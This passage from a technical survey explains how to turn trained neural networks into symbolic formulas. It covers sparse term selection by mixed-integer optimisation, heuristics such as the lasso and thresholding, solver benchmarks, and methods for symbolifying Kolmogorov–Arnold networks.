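Columns also differ in size, which matters when a selection method compares coefficients. *A toolkit for data-driven discovery of governing equations in high-noise regimes* (Delahunt and Kutz, 2021) gives the example of an input x that stays near 10, so that x² is about ten times as large as x. A coefficient of 0.05 on x² then has the same effect as 0.5 on x, but a method that deletes every coefficient below 0.1 would still remove x² and keep x.

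Li and colleagues recommend normalising the columns (rescaling them to a common size) when their magnitudes differ greatly. Delahunt and Kutz warn that this can introduce the opposite bias, because it treats x² and x equally even though the actual coefficient of x² is ten times smaller and, in noisy data, more volatile. The volatility is less of a concern for a noiseless network. Exact selection by squared error alone avoids the scaling issue, because multiplying a column by ten divides its coefficient by ten and leaves the best fit unchanged.

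Rescaling columns that are nearly parallel leaves them nearly parallel. If the inputs are spread evenly from 9 to 11, x and x² have a correlation of 0.9997. If the input is measured from the middle of its range, as u = x − 10, the correlation between u and u² is zero. However, x² then becomes 100 + 20u + u², so a law with one term in x can have three in u. The analyst can select terms in u and convert the result back to x, but the shortest formula in u may not give the shortest one in x.

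### Constants inside a function

The method needs each unknown constant to multiply a whole column. In a·sin(ωx), least squares can find a, but the column of sin(ωx) values can't be computed until ω has a value. The same is true of decay rates and exponents, so the exp(t) term in Wilson and Sahinidis's library could not produce the exp(−0.42t) and exp(−0.97t) in their law.

Some constants inside a function are easy to rewrite as coefficients outside it. For example, sin(ωx + φ) = cos φ · sin ωx + sin φ · cos ωx, so once ω is fixed, a sine with shift φ is a weighted sum of two columns. Ratios can sometimes be rearranged too. If y = ax/(K + x), multiplying both sides by K + x gives xy = ax − Ky, in which both constants are ordinary coefficients. Basiri and Nicholson mention a variant of SINDy that uses this kind of cross-multiplication. However, least squares then minimises the original error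 multiplied by K + x, so errors at large x count for more.

The usual way to handle an unknown frequency is to include sin(ωx) and cos(ωx) in the library for a grid of fixed values of ω. Frequencies from 0.1 to 10 in steps of 0.1 add 200 functions for a single input. The true frequency can still be 0.05 away from the nearest grid value, which at x = 10 makes the sine wrong by up to about 0.5, half its amplitude. Keeping the error below 0.01 up to x = 10 requires steps of 0.002, or about 10,000 functions. Neighbouring sines then differ by at most 0.02 over that range, so the library fills with near-duplicates. A function with two inner constants needs a separate library entry for every pair of grid values.

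A coarse grid of frequencies can also produce a misleading formula. Suppose the network computes sin(1.05x) and the grid offers frequencies 1.0 and 1.1. The average of sin(x) and sin(1.1x) equals sin(1.05x) · cos(0.05x), which differs from the network's output by at most 0.12 up to x = 10. A selection method that allows two terms will therefore tend to use both, giving a formula with two oscillations where the network has one.

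Grids work better when a few values cover the plausible range. Kraus (2026), in *Sparse, admissible and interpretable*, models the energy stored in stretched rubber as a sum of powers of the stretch, with 17 possible exponents between −6 and 10 and at most three terms. This gives 833 combinations of exponents, few enough to test them all. For natural rubber the best exponents were −1, 2 and 7, with a relative error of 4.2 per cent. For a structural silicone they were −6, 2 and 3, with an error of 16.2 per cent. Kraus attributes the larger error to features of the silicone tests, such as scatter between specimens. But −6 is the lowest exponent in the grid, so a lower one might have fitted better.

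Other methods adjust the inner constants during fitting, which makes the fit a harder, non-linear problem.

### Four libraries on the same strength tests

Kraus also compared four libraries on data from physical tests. The task was to find a limit surface, the boundary between the stresses that a material withstands and those at which it fails. (For the silicone, Kraus used strains instead of stresses.) Because no neural network was involved, the results are relevant to choosing a library but can't show how well any of the four would describe a network.

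The basic library had 38 terms, each a product of powers of three quantities that describe the stress. A second library added 53 cosine terms to these, making 91. A third added 21 terms to the basic 38, making 59. Those 21 terms use a shape function that engineers already use for materials whose limit surfaces have sharp corners, and the method adjusted the function's two inner constants during fitting. The fourth library combined all the terms, for a total of 112.

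The table gives the error on tests held out from the fit, as the root-mean-square difference between the logarithms of predicted and measured strength. An error of 0.05 corresponds to about 5 per cent. The number of selected terms is in brackets.

| Material | 38 powers | 91, with cosines | 59, with shape function | 112, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter foam | 0.081 (3) | 0.072 (5) | 0.070 (5) | 0.070 (5) |
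| Denser foam | 0.060 (7) | 0.058 (7) | 0.060 (7) | 0.058 (7) |
| Polyamide | 0.047 (2) | 0.047 (2) | 0.043 (1) | 0.043 (1) |
| Concrete | 0.194 (3) | 0.194 (3) | 0.044 (5) | 0.052 (3) |
| Silicone | 0.094 (3) | 0.094 (3) | 0.086 (2) | 0.086 (2) |

For concrete, adding the shape function cut the error to less than a quarter of its previous value, while adding 53 cosine terms changed nothing. In the tests, concrete was 10.5 times as strong in compression as in tension. The formula from the basic library gave a ratio of 7.5, and the one with the shape function gave 10.1. The choice of library made much less difference for the other materials.

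The concrete result is based on only ten tests, and the five-term formula has seven adjustable constants, including the two inside the shape function. But a two-term formula with the shape function already had an error of 0.058, so most of the improvement came from one suitable function rather than the extra terms. The combined library includes the whole library of 59 but did slightly worse, a difference that means little with so few tests, because the rule for choosing the number of terms selected three instead of five.

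The larger library also took more work to search. Kraus tested every support of up to three terms, 9,177 for the basic library and 234,248 for the combined one.

In simulated tests, where the true surface was known, the combined library did not always recover its form. For one surface, a sum of three terms from the basic library, the combined library was just as accurate, with an error of 0.003, but produced a formula with two terms, one of them built from the shape function. Kraus explains that when terms are nearly equivalent, the set of selected terms is less stable than the surface it describes.

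## Selecting the terms by mixed-integer optimisation

Once the analyst has sampled the network and built the library, choosing the terms is a regression problem. Let y be the list of the network's outputs at the n sampled inputs, and let Θ be the table with one column for each of the p library functions. With coefficients ξ, the surrogate's values on the sample are Θξ. The task is to

minimise ‖y − Θξ‖² + λ‖ξ‖²

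over the coefficients ξ₁, …, ξₚ and a set of switches z₁, …, zₚ. Every switch is 0 or 1, at most k of them are 1, and ξⱼ = 0 whenever zⱼ = 0.

Here ‖v‖² means the sum of the squares of the numbers in v, so the first part is the squared error. The second part is a ridge penalty, with a weight λ that the analyst sets. It discourages pairs of large coefficients that nearly cancel, which correlated columns tend to produce. It also shrinks every coefficient a little, so Bertsimas and Gurnee (2022), who applied this formulation to SINDy in *Learning Sparse Nonlinear Dynamics via Mixed-Integer Optimization*, usually refitted the chosen terms by ordinary least squares after selection. The penalty also makes the scaling of the columns matter again, because multiplying a column by ten divides its penalty by a hundred.

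An analyst could add a fixed penalty to the error for each term instead of limiting the number of terms to k. Bertsimas and Gurnee prefer the limit, because some formulas that are the best of their size are not optimal under any penalty. Suppose the lowest errors with zero, one and two terms are 2, 1.5 and 0. No penalty selects the one-term formula, because it beats the empty formula only if the penalty is below 0.5 and beats the two-term formula only if the penalty is above 1.5.

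### Linking the switches to the coefficients

There are two common ways to write the last condition, ξⱼ = 0 whenever zⱼ = 0, for a solver. The first uses a bound M on the size of the coefficients:

−Mzⱼ ≤ ξⱼ ≤ Mzⱼ.

This range forces the coefficient to be 0 when the switch is 0 and lets it lie anywhere between −M and M when the switch is 1. This is the big-M method, and its weakness is that someone has to choose M. If M is too small, the range excludes the best coefficients and the solver finds the optimum of the wrong problem. If M is very large, the search slows down.

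The second way uses specially ordered sets of type 1 (SOS-1), which are groups of variables in which at most one can be nonzero. Each library function has the group {ξⱼ, 1 − zⱼ}. If zⱼ is 0, then 1 − zⱼ is 1, so the coefficient ξⱼ must be 0. If zⱼ is 1, ξⱼ can take any value, so no bound on it is needed. Bertsimas and Gurnee chose this version because it was the most numerically stable and the easiest to combine with other constraints. They note that general-purpose solvers can handle at most a few thousand such sets.

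In either version, the number of samples drops out before the search begins. Multiplying out the squared error gives

‖y − Θξ‖² = ξᵀ(ΘᵀΘ)ξ − 2(Θᵀy)ᵀξ + yᵀy,

where ᵀ swaps rows and columns. The last part is a constant. The sample affects the rest only through Θᵀy, which is a list of p numbers, and ΘᵀΘ, a p × p table of sums of products of columns. For the library of 84 cubic polynomials in six variables, ΘᵀΘ has 3,570 distinct entries, whether the analyst queried the network a thousand times or ten million times.

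In timing tests, Bertsimas and Gurnee found that the solver was often faster with more data, partly because fewer sets of terms fit a large sample well. This suits neural networks, since querying one for more samples takes little compute. Working with ΘᵀΘ does lose some numerical precision, because its condition number is the square of that of Θ.

### Branch and bound

Solvers find the best support by branch and bound, which avoids fitting every support separately:

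1. The solver relaxes the problem by letting each switch take any value between 0 and 1. The relaxed problem is convex, so it has no false minima and is quick to solve. Relaxing only adds options, so the relaxed minimum is a lower bound on the error of every permitted formula.
2. The solver keeps the best permitted formula found so far, called the incumbent.
3. It picks a library function and splits the problem in two, with the function's switch fixed at 0 in one half and at 1 in the other.
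4. It computes a lower bound for each half. If the bound is no better than the incumbent's error, the solver discards that half and all the supports in it. This is called pruning.
5. It continues splitting and pruning until the lowest remaining bound equals the incumbent's error. The difference between the two is the gap, and a gap of zero proves that the incumbent is optimal.

Suppose the library has three functions, whose values at three sample inputs are a = (1, 0, 0), b = (0, 1, 0) and c = (1, 1, 1). The network's outputs are y = (1, 1, 0), λ is 0, and the analyst allows one term. The solver uses a simple relaxation that ignores the limit on the number of terms.

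It first fits all three functions, which gives the coefficients 1, 1 and 0 and a squared error of 0. This formula has two terms, so it isn't permitted, but its error sets the lower bound at 0. The incumbent is c alone, with a coefficient of 2/3 and a squared error of 2/3.

The solver then splits on a. If the formula includes a, it can't include any other function, and the error is 1, so the solver prunes that half. Without a, the best fit uses b and c and has an error of 1/2. That is below 2/3, so the solver then splits on b. With b in the formula the error is 1, and without b only c remains, with an error of 2/3. The lower bound has risen from 0 to 1/2 to 2/3 and now equals the incumbent's error, which proves that c is the best single function.

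A better relaxation would have given a first lower bound closer to the optimum. Under the big-M method, relaxed switches still require |ξ₁| + … + |ξₚ| ≤ kM. In this example, the first lower bound is 1/3 with M = 1 but falls to 0 with M = 2 or more, so a needlessly large M slows the search. With M = 1/2, c can't take its best coefficient, and the solver reports an error of 3/4 as the optimum. Justin, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Mixed-Integer Optimization for Responsible Machine Learning*, explain that how close the relaxation is often predicts how hard a problem is better than the number of variables or constraints.

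### What the certificate proves

A gap of zero means that no other set of at most k functions from this library fits this sample better, given the chosen λ. In practice, solvers stop once the gap is within a small tolerance. *OKRidge* (Liu, Rosen and colleagues, 2023) used a relative gap of one in ten thousand. A solver that runs out of time still returns the best solution it has found, along with the remaining gap.

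Another support may fit as well or nearly as well as the one certified optimal. *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (Liu and Lodi, 2026) adapts branch and bound to collect every support whose error is within a chosen percentage of the optimum. The method prunes a subproblem only when its lower bound lies outside that margin.

The certificate also does not show that the formula is the target law. For the circuit network, exact selection with two terms would certify the formula with the spurious quadratic term. A certified formula can also fit poorly if the library is bad. In the example above, c is provably the best single function, yet it leaves a third of the sum of squared outputs unexplained. Finally, the certificate covers only the sampled inputs.

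### Greedy search, the lasso and thresholding

Greedy search, which statisticians call forward stepwise selection, starts with an empty formula and repeatedly adds the function that reduces the error most. Suppose the analyst now allows two terms from the library of a, b and c. Alone, a and b each leave an error of 1 and c leaves 2/3, so greedy search takes c first. It then adds a or b, and the best formula it can reach, such as ½a + ½c, has an error of 1/2. Exact selection finds a + b, with an error of 0. Greedy search misses this formula because the best single function, c, isn't part of the best pair, and greedy search can't remove a function it has already added.

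Liu and colleagues reduce this problem with beam search, which keeps several of the best partial formulas at each step. A beam of two would keep a or b alongside c after the first step and then find a + b. Beam search doesn't prove that the formula it finds is optimal, so they use it to supply good incumbents for branch and bound.

The lasso replaces the limit on the number of terms with a penalty on the absolute size of the coefficients. It minimises

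‖y − Θξ‖² + τ(|ξ₁| + … + |ξₚ|),

where the analyst sets τ. This problem is convex, and the penalty makes some coefficients exactly zero. However, it doesn't necessarily remove the right ones. In the example, the lasso selects c alone when τ is at least 1 and less than 4. For any smaller positive τ it uses all three functions, with coefficients 1 − τ, 1 − τ and τ/2. No positive τ makes it select just a and b, even though they fit perfectly.

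The lasso also shrinks the coefficients it keeps. Justin and colleagues used it on a dataset of 1,993 cities with 100 variables, some of them on crime, and set the penalty so that four variables remained. The resulting formula fit the data poorly. They attribute this to the penalty, which only approximates a limit on the number of terms, but shrinkage may account for much of the error, since a penalty strong enough to remove 96 variables also shrinks the coefficients of the other four. The relaxed lasso mixes the lasso's coefficients with those from a least-squares fit of the same terms, which undoes some or all of the shrinkage. In the example, refitting all three functions by least squares gives the correct coefficients, 1, 1 and 0.

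Sequential thresholding, the original SINDy method, starts from the full library and repeatedly deletes terms with small coefficients and refits the rest. It succeeds in the example because the least-squares fit of all three functions gives c a coefficient of 0. It fails when a necessary coefficient is small or when the full fit is misleading. In the earlier example with x and sin x, an error of half a per cent in one of the two outputs changed the full fit from x to 2.00x − 1.00 sin x. A threshold of 0.5 keeps both terms. A threshold of 1.5 deletes the sine, but refitting then gives x a coefficient of 1.004, so the next round deletes x as well. Exact selection with k = 1 returns 1.004x, which is within 0.0005 of the network at both sampled inputs.

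### Comparisons on systems with known equations

Bertsimas and Gurnee compared exact selection with four heuristics: sequential thresholding, two related methods, and a greedy method that removes terms one at a time. They did not test the lasso. They used nine systems with known equations, including the Lorenz system, a predator–prey model and two partial differential equations. They simulated each system from 50 random starting points and added noise to the simulated measurements. One of their main scores was the number of terms that the formula and the true equation shared, divided by the number of terms that appeared in either.

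In the first experiment they deliberately used larger libraries than necessary, with all polynomials up to degree five for the Lorenz system (56 functions) and the Hopf system (21), and up to degree three for a six-variable plasma model (84). With 0.2 per cent noise, exact selection found more accurate formulas from less data for all three systems. Its advantage was modest for the Lorenz system and large for the others. The Hopf equations contain a coefficient of −0.05 alongside coefficients of 1, and thresholding could not reliably keep such a small term even with little noise. For the plasma model, many combinations of the 84 functions fitted a short simulation well, and the heuristics made early mistakes that they could not correct. The advantage of exact selection shrank when the libraries included only polynomials up to the necessary degree.

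Some of that advantage may come from how the researchers tuned the methods. They chose k for exact selection from 1 to 5, and no equation in these three systems has more than four terms. The thresholding methods had no such limit on the number of terms. The researchers also stopped the solver after 30 seconds per equation, so some of its formulas may not have been proven optimal.

In later tests with more noise, exact selection was still clearly better than the heuristics at low and medium noise levels, but only about as good at very high levels. Bertsimas and Gurnee acknowledge that heuristics find the correct terms when the library is small and the coefficients are of similar size.

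The library contained the true terms for all nine systems, so the experiments tested how well each method picks the right functions out of many. They can't show which method copes best when the library lacks some of the true terms, which is likely to be common when the data come from a network.

Mixed-integer solvers can also impose other conditions on the coefficients. One of the nine systems was an oscillator whose forces derive from a potential energy, so its coefficients must satisfy certain equations. Imposing those equations improved the formulas, especially with little data, without lengthening the solver's run. An added constraint can never reduce the best achievable error on the sample. If a formula is fitted to a network that violates the physics, the constraint makes the formula a worse description of the network, though perhaps a better approximation to the physical law.

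A larger benchmark was more favourable to thresholding. In *Benchmarking sparse system identification with low-dimensional chaos*, Kaptanoglu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested several methods on 70 chaotic systems with three or four variables. The original thresholding method and Bertsimas and Gurnee's exact method both performed strongly. To tune thresholding, they tried 300 thresholds on ten subsamples of the data for each system, which produced 210,000 formulas in only about ten minutes on one processor. The library held all polynomial terms up to degree four, which is 35 functions for three variables and 70 for four, and again contained every true term by design. For libraries of this size, carefully tuned thresholding may be good enough.

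### The case against exact selection

When data are noisy, the set of terms that fits the sample best may do so partly by fitting the noise. Hastie, Tibshirani and Tibshirani (2017), in *Extended Comparisons of Best Subset Selection, Forward Stepwise Selection, and the Lasso*, investigated this after other researchers had reported that exact selection consistently predicted better than the lasso and greedy search. They simulated data with 10 to 1,000 candidate variables and varied the signal-to-noise ratio (the variance of the true signal divided by that of the noise) from 0.05 to 6.

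The lasso predicted new data better than exact selection when the signal-to-noise ratio was low, but exact selection generally did better when it was high. In one set of simulations, exact selection overtook the lasso at a ratio of about 1.22 with 10 candidates and 100 samples, and at about 0.42 with 100 candidates and 500 samples. With 1,000 candidates and at most 100 samples, it often did not overtake the lasso at any ratio tested. Hastie and colleagues explain that shrinkage makes the lasso less sensitive to noise but introduces a bias that matters more when the signal is strong. The relaxed lasso, which can adjust the amount of shrinkage, did as well as the best method in nearly all cases.

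This objection is much weaker for a formula fitted to a network, because the network's outputs contain no measurement noise. Hastie and colleagues write that when there is no noise and some combination of the candidates fits the data exactly, exact selection finds the sparsest such combination. The lasso generally does not, so they consider it fair to regard the lasso as a heuristic in this case. A real network will seldom match a short formula exactly, but the analyst can take enough samples that a formula is unlikely to fit by accident. This could still happen with a sample as small as SLIME's default of ten points.

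Their study also measured prediction accuracy, and they note that the results might differ if the methods were judged on whether they chose the right variables. They limited the solver to three minutes for each value of k. With 100 candidates, it proved that about 18 of 50 formulas were optimal on average, and with 1,000 candidates, fewer than two. Longer runs might have improved its results, particularly in the largest problems at high signal-to-noise ratios.

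They also found that greedy search predicted about as well as exact selection throughout and was far faster. With 100 candidates, computing formulas of every size up to 50 terms took about two hours with exact selection, 0.8 seconds with greedy search and 0.009 seconds with the lasso. Liu and colleagues likewise report that on their synthetic data many heuristics found the optimal set of terms without branch and bound.

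But these synthetic candidates were easier to tell apart than the functions in most libraries. In the simulations by Hastie and colleagues, neighbouring variables had a correlation of at most 0.7, and the correlation fell quickly with distance. Liu and colleagues therefore tested the methods on differential equations with polynomial libraries, whose columns are highly correlated. None of the heuristics recovered the true terms of the Hopf system, but every method succeeded on the Lorenz system when the simulation was long enough.

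### Solver speed and scale

According to Hastie and colleagues, statisticians long thought exact selection impractical with more than about 30 to 40 candidates. Mixed-integer solvers such as the commercial program Gurobi raised that limit to hundreds or thousands. In one run, Gurobi found the best 8 of 100 candidates in about three minutes, where brute force would have had to check about 186 billion combinations, but most problems of that size took an hour or more. The solver often finds the best formula early and spends the rest of the time raising the lower bound to prove that the formula is the best.

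OKRidge, the program by Liu and colleagues, speeds up the proof with a lower bound that is quick to compute. It first fits the whole library by ridge regression. A formula with k terms must set at least p − k of the fitted coefficients to zero, and this raises the penalised error by at least

(λ + μ) × (the sum of the p − k smallest squared coefficients),

where μ is the smallest eigenvalue of ΘᵀΘ. It is the least amount by which the squared error can rise when the coefficients move a distance of 1 from their best values. In the three-function example with k = 1, μ is 0.27 and the two smallest squared coefficients are 0 and 1. The lower bound therefore starts at 0.27 instead of 0, without anyone having to choose M. When columns are nearly dependent, μ is close to zero and the bound adds little, which helps to explain why correlated libraries take longer.

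Liu and colleagues tested OKRidge on up to 5,000 candidates with 100,000 samples and k = 10. It was usually orders of magnitude faster than Gurobi, although Gurobi was faster with fewer than about 100 candidates. In a test with 3,000 candidates, 3,000 to 7,000 samples and a correlation of 0.9 between neighbouring columns, no program finished within an hour.

They also repeated the plasma experiment with polynomials up to degree five, which gives 462 functions. OKRidge was much faster than Bertsimas and Gurnee's method and identified the true terms more accurately. Two exact solvers that finish the same problem must reach the same minimum, so the difference in accuracy probably comes from runs that hit a time limit or from different settings.

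In May 2026, Liu and Lodi described a solver that uses a graphics processor (GPU) to handle many subproblems of the branch-and-bound search at once. They compared it with two commercial solvers, Gurobi and MOSEK, and with their earlier program OKGLM, which handles one subproblem at a time. The table gives the time in seconds each solver took to find and certify the best ten-term formula on synthetic data, with a limit of three hours. In these data, neighbouring columns had a correlation of 0.9, and there were as many samples as candidates.

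| Candidates | Gurobi | MOSEK | OKGLM | GPU batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 264 | 455 | 1,065 | 22 |
| 1,000 | 1,845 | 2,783 | 1,122 | 24 |
| 2,000 | 3,198 | 7,858 | 464 | 21 |
| 4,000 | 9,717 | 10,498 | 87 | 17 |
| 8,000 | over 10,800 | over 10,800 | 110 | 15 |
| 16,000 | over 10,800 | out of memory | 229 | 31 |

The new solver took about as long with 500 candidates as with 4,000. The smaller problems also had fewer samples, which makes it harder to rule out competing supports. The solver examined 6,089 subproblems with 500 candidates and 565 with 4,000. On a real dataset of bank customers with 4,735 candidates, it certified a ten-term formula in 52 seconds, compared with 65 minutes for OKGLM. Gurobi had made no measurable progress on the proof after three hours.

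Their largest test had 89,989 candidates and a yes-or-no outcome, so they used logistic regression. The GPU solver certified a 45-term formula in 37 minutes. The GPU did not help when the search was very small. OKGLM certified a five-term formula for the same data in 19 seconds, while the GPU solver took 34.

These sizes cover some of the libraries an analyst might want for a language model. The cubic library for 32 compressed inputs, which has 6,545 functions, is within the table's range, but the degree-five library is much larger than the largest test. The times may not apply to these libraries, however, because the true coefficients in the synthetic data were all 1 and Liu and Lodi set M to 2, a tighter bound than an analyst could safely choose for an unfamiliar network. Polynomial columns may also be more strongly correlated than the synthetic ones.

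No study appears to have compared exact with heuristic selection on the outputs of a trained network. Results from equation discovery suggest that exact selection would help most when the library is large and its functions are correlated, or when the coefficients differ widely in size. An analyst can check a particular network by running a heuristic first and giving its formula to the solver as a starting solution. If the solver proves that no other choice of the same number of terms fits better, the heuristic was good enough. If it runs out of time, the remaining optimality gap limits how much another choice could improve the fit.

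## Selecting functions inside Kolmogorov–Arnold networks

A library grows quickly with the number of inputs, mostly because it needs products of inputs. In a Kolmogorov–Arnold network (KAN), every learned function has only one input, so a short library may be enough for each.

An ordinary network multiplies the numbers entering a unit by weights, adds them up and applies a fixed function such as ReLU. In a KAN, each connection carries a learned function of its own, called an edge function, and the nodes only add. If a layer receives the numbers x₁, x₂, …, its jth node outputs

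φⱼ₁(x₁) + φⱼ₂(x₂) + …,

and the next layer takes these outputs as its inputs. An edge function is usually a spline, a smooth curve made of short polynomial pieces, and training adjusts its shape.

A KAN whose nodes only add can still multiply two inputs. Since xy = ¼(x + y)² − ¼(x − y)², it can add and subtract the inputs in one layer and square the results in the next. Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold proved in 1957 that one-variable functions and addition are enough to build any continuous function of several variables on a bounded range, though the one-variable functions need not be simple. A group including Ziming Liu and Max Tegmark introduced KANs in 2024, and a later version added nodes that multiply.

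To turn a KAN into a formula, the analyst replaces each edge function with c·f(ax + b) + d, where f comes from a library and a, b, c and d are fitted constants. Because a and b are adjustable, the library needs only one sine entry to cover all frequencies, rather than a grid of entries. However, the search for a and b can get stuck at a poor solution.

Each additional edge also multiplies the number of possible function assignments. Sovrano, Losavio and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Symbolic Regression for Robustness-Improved Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, use a library of 25 functions. Their standard network has five adding nodes and two multiplying nodes between input and output. With two inputs, it has 25 edges before pruning, so there are 25²⁵, or about 9 × 10³⁴, ways to assign functions to the edges.

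### Replacing one edge at a time

The standard method avoids this number by treating each edge separately. It samples the edge function over the inputs that reach it, fits each library function's four constants to the samples, and keeps the function with the smallest error, sometimes after adding a penalty for complexity. Sovrano and colleagues call this AutoSym.

One weakness is that several functions can fit the same edge equally well, as x and sin x do on a narrow range. The adjustable constants make this more common. Between −1 and 1, for example, 200 − 200 cos(0.1x) differs from x² by less than 0.001. The choice of function may then depend on small details of the spline or on where the search for the constants started.

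Replacing each edge with a close fit can also produce a formula that fails as a whole. Suppose a KAN has one input x between 0 and 1 and two edges in a row. The inner edge computes u = x³, the outer edge computes √u, and the library holds only x, x² and √x. The library matches the outer edge exactly, and its best fit to the inner edge is 1.5(x − 0.2)² − 0.01, with an R² of 0.996. But this expression is negative for x between about 0.12 and 0.28, so the combined formula has no real value on about a sixth of the input range.

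A straight line fits the inner edge much worse, with an R² of 0.84. But if the inner edge is u = x and the outer edge is refitted as 0.571(u + 0.4)² − 0.110, the whole formula's error never exceeds 0.02. Fitting each edge separately would never find this pair, because it rules out the line based on the inner edge alone.

Sometimes the edges learn functions that resemble nothing in the library. In *Softly Symbolifying Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks*, Bagrow and Bongard (2026) trained a KAN on sin(x)/x for x between 1 and 15. The network multiplied the outputs of two edges, so one edge could have learned sin x and the other 1/x. It predicted accurately, but neither edge matched a simple function. The product stays the same if one factor is multiplied by any function that is never zero and the other is divided by it, and ordinary training does not favour the simple pair, sin x and 1/x.

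### Trying each function in the whole network

Sovrano and colleagues propose to judge each replacement by its effect on the complete network. Their greedy method, GSR, starts from a trained KAN and works as follows:

1. It ranks the edges by importance and takes the most important one that is still a spline.
2. It puts a library function on that edge, trains the whole network for a short time, and measures the error on held-out data. It then restores the network and tries the next function.
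3. It installs the function that gave the lowest error and returns to the first step.

In the example above, the other edge could adapt during each trial. But a spline on the outer edge can compensate for any of the three candidates on the inner one, so early trials may mostly measure how quickly the network adjusts. GSR also never revisits a function it has installed.

Each trial took 100 training steps, so testing a library of 25 functions takes 2,500 steps per edge, compared with 200 for each ordinary stage of training. The same paper therefore describes GMP (gated matching pursuit), which needs less computation. GMP uses no splines and starts each edge as a weighted average of all 25 functions, with weights that add up to 1. Training adjusts the weights together with the constants. Penalties push the weights towards a single function, while pruning cuts the candidates on each edge to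 ten and then to five. GMP selects the function with the largest weight, subject to a final round of GSR among the remaining five.

The researchers tested the methods on ten physics equations from the Feynman collection, a standard benchmark for symbolic regression. They varied the network's width, the strength of regularisation and the number of pruning rounds, and took the median error over these settings. They also ran AutoSym and GSR on FastKAN, which builds edge functions from bell-shaped curves instead of splines. The table gives the median squared error on test data for four of the equations.

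| Equation | AutoSym | AutoSym, FastKAN | GSR | GSR, FastKAN | GMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friction, F = μN | 9.49 | 1.03 | 0.033 | 0.021 | 0.123 |
| Kinetic energy in three dimensions | 69.4 | 9.59 | 0.643 | 1.02 | no valid run |
| Relativistic mass | 0.0736 | 0.0452 | 0.0024 | 0.0013 | 0.0106 |
| Bohr magneton | 0.00022 | 0.00003 | 0.00067 | 0.00049 | 0.0057 |

The paper's headline figure, a 99.8 per cent reduction in error, comes from the friction law. AutoSym's failure there is striking because the law is only a product of two numbers and the network had nodes that multiply. GSR with ordinary splines already reduced the error to 0.033, so most of the improvement came from testing functions in the whole network.

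One of the two GSR versions had the lowest median error on seven of the ten equations, and AutoSym with FastKAN did on the other three. For the Bohr magneton, GSR did worse than plain AutoSym. GMP never had the lowest median and produced no valid run for some equations. Sovrano and colleagues suspect that pruning removed useful functions before the weights had separated. They also note that the methods used different amounts of computation, so some of GSR's advantage may come from its extra training.

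These errors measure how closely the final formula fits data from the target law. They don't show whether it matches the original KAN, which GSR retrains as it goes, or whether it recovers the law's form. Sovrano and colleagues inspected the formulas but don't report how often the formulas were correct, partly because different expressions can be indistinguishable on a bounded range.

If no library function suits an edge, GSR still uses the least bad one, because it has no rule for rejecting a poor replacement. The analyst can limit how many edges GSR converts and leave the rest as splines. GMP doesn't offer this option because it has no splines.

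### Gates on the terms of each edge

Bagrow and Bongard's method, S2KAN, chooses functions during training. Each edge function is a weighted sum of library functions, sines and cosines at whole-number frequencies, a spline, and sometimes a family of polynomials. Every term has a gate that is 1 if the term is in use and 0 otherwise, much like the switches in mixed-integer optimisation. An edge can keep several terms, so choosing them is a small sparse-selection problem. The library functions have no inner constants, but earlier layers can scale and shift their inputs.

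Gradient training can't adjust a switch that jumps between 0 and 1. S2KAN therefore replaces each gate during training with a random number

z = min(1, max(0, 1.2s − 0.1)), where s = σ((log u − log(1 − u) + α)/τ).

Here σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), u is a fresh random number between 0 and 1, τ is fixed at 2/3, and α is adjusted during training. Because s is stretched slightly beyond the range from 0 to 1 and then clipped to it, z is often exactly 0 or exactly 1. The probability that z is not zero is p = σ(α + 1.6), which changes smoothly with α. When training ends, S2KAN keeps the terms with p above ½ and drops the rest.

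Adding up the probabilities gives k, the expected number of terms in use. A spline counts as 15 because it has 15 adjustable numbers. With n training examples, S2KAN minimises

½ log(mean squared error) + βk(log n)/(2n).

This follows minimum description length, which favours the model that takes the fewest bits to write down together with its errors. The analyst can change β, but its reference value is 1. At that value, with 800 examples, an extra term is worthwhile if it reduces the squared error by more than about 0.8 per cent, while a spline must reduce it by about 12 per cent.

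When trained on sin(x)/x with 1/x in the library, S2KAN learned a sine on one edge and a reciprocal on the other. Bagrow and Bongard compared S2KAN with an ordinary KAN on four sets of real measurements. The table gives medians over 30 runs. "Matched edges" is the share of active edges that a single function c·f(ax + b) + d reproduces with an R² of at least 0.9999, where f is x, x² or a sine.

| Dataset | R², KAN | R², S2KAN | Parameters, KAN | Parameters, S2KAN | Matched edges, KAN | Matched edges, S2KAN |
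|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airfoil noise | 0.911 | 0.912 | 450 | 104 | 10.5% | 22.4% |
| Concrete strength | 0.915 | 0.894 | 6,720 | 76 | 0% | 77.8% |
| Power plant output | 0.932 | 0.937 | 375 | 37 | 0% | 35.5% |
| Superconductor temperature | 0.696 | 0.682 | 450 | 61 | 0% | 19.4% |

The zeros mean that on three of the datasets, the typical KAN had no edge that one of these functions could match closely, which helps to explain why edge-by-edge replacement does badly. Bagrow and Bongard acknowledge that S2KAN has some advantage on this measure because it trains with the same kinds of functions that are used in the test. S2KAN's models were much smaller, with little loss of accuracy.

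The smaller model's predictions for concrete were also more realistic. Concrete normally gets stronger with age, but the ordinary KAN predicted a drop of more than 1 megapascal at some point for 63.5 per cent of recipes, compared with 8.8 per cent for S2KAN. Sparsity was less helpful in a simulated ecosystem with chaotic population changes. At β = 1, S2KAN reduced the number of parameters from 405 to about 88, but its one-step error was five times as large and the typical model was no longer chaotic.

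Bagrow and Bongard call the share of matched edges symbolic fidelity, though it measures neither fidelity to a network nor recovery of a law. Their tests on ten known formulas, the Nguyen benchmark, illustrate the difference. Two of the formulas, log(x + 1) + log(x² + 1) and √x, use functions missing from S2KAN's library, which had no logarithm or square root. On the larger networks, two functions were still enough to match between 78 and 100 per cent of S2KAN's edges closely.

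S2KAN can also keep too many terms when the library is adequate. For x³ + x² + x on a single-edge network, the median k was about 20, although three terms would have been enough because the library had x, x² and a cubic polynomial. One likely reason is that the objective depends on proportional reductions in error, so extra terms can improve it even when the error is already tiny. Across all ten formulas and three network sizes, the typical error was at most 1 per cent of the output's standard deviation in 23 of 30 cases for S2KAN and 29 of 30 for the ordinary KAN.

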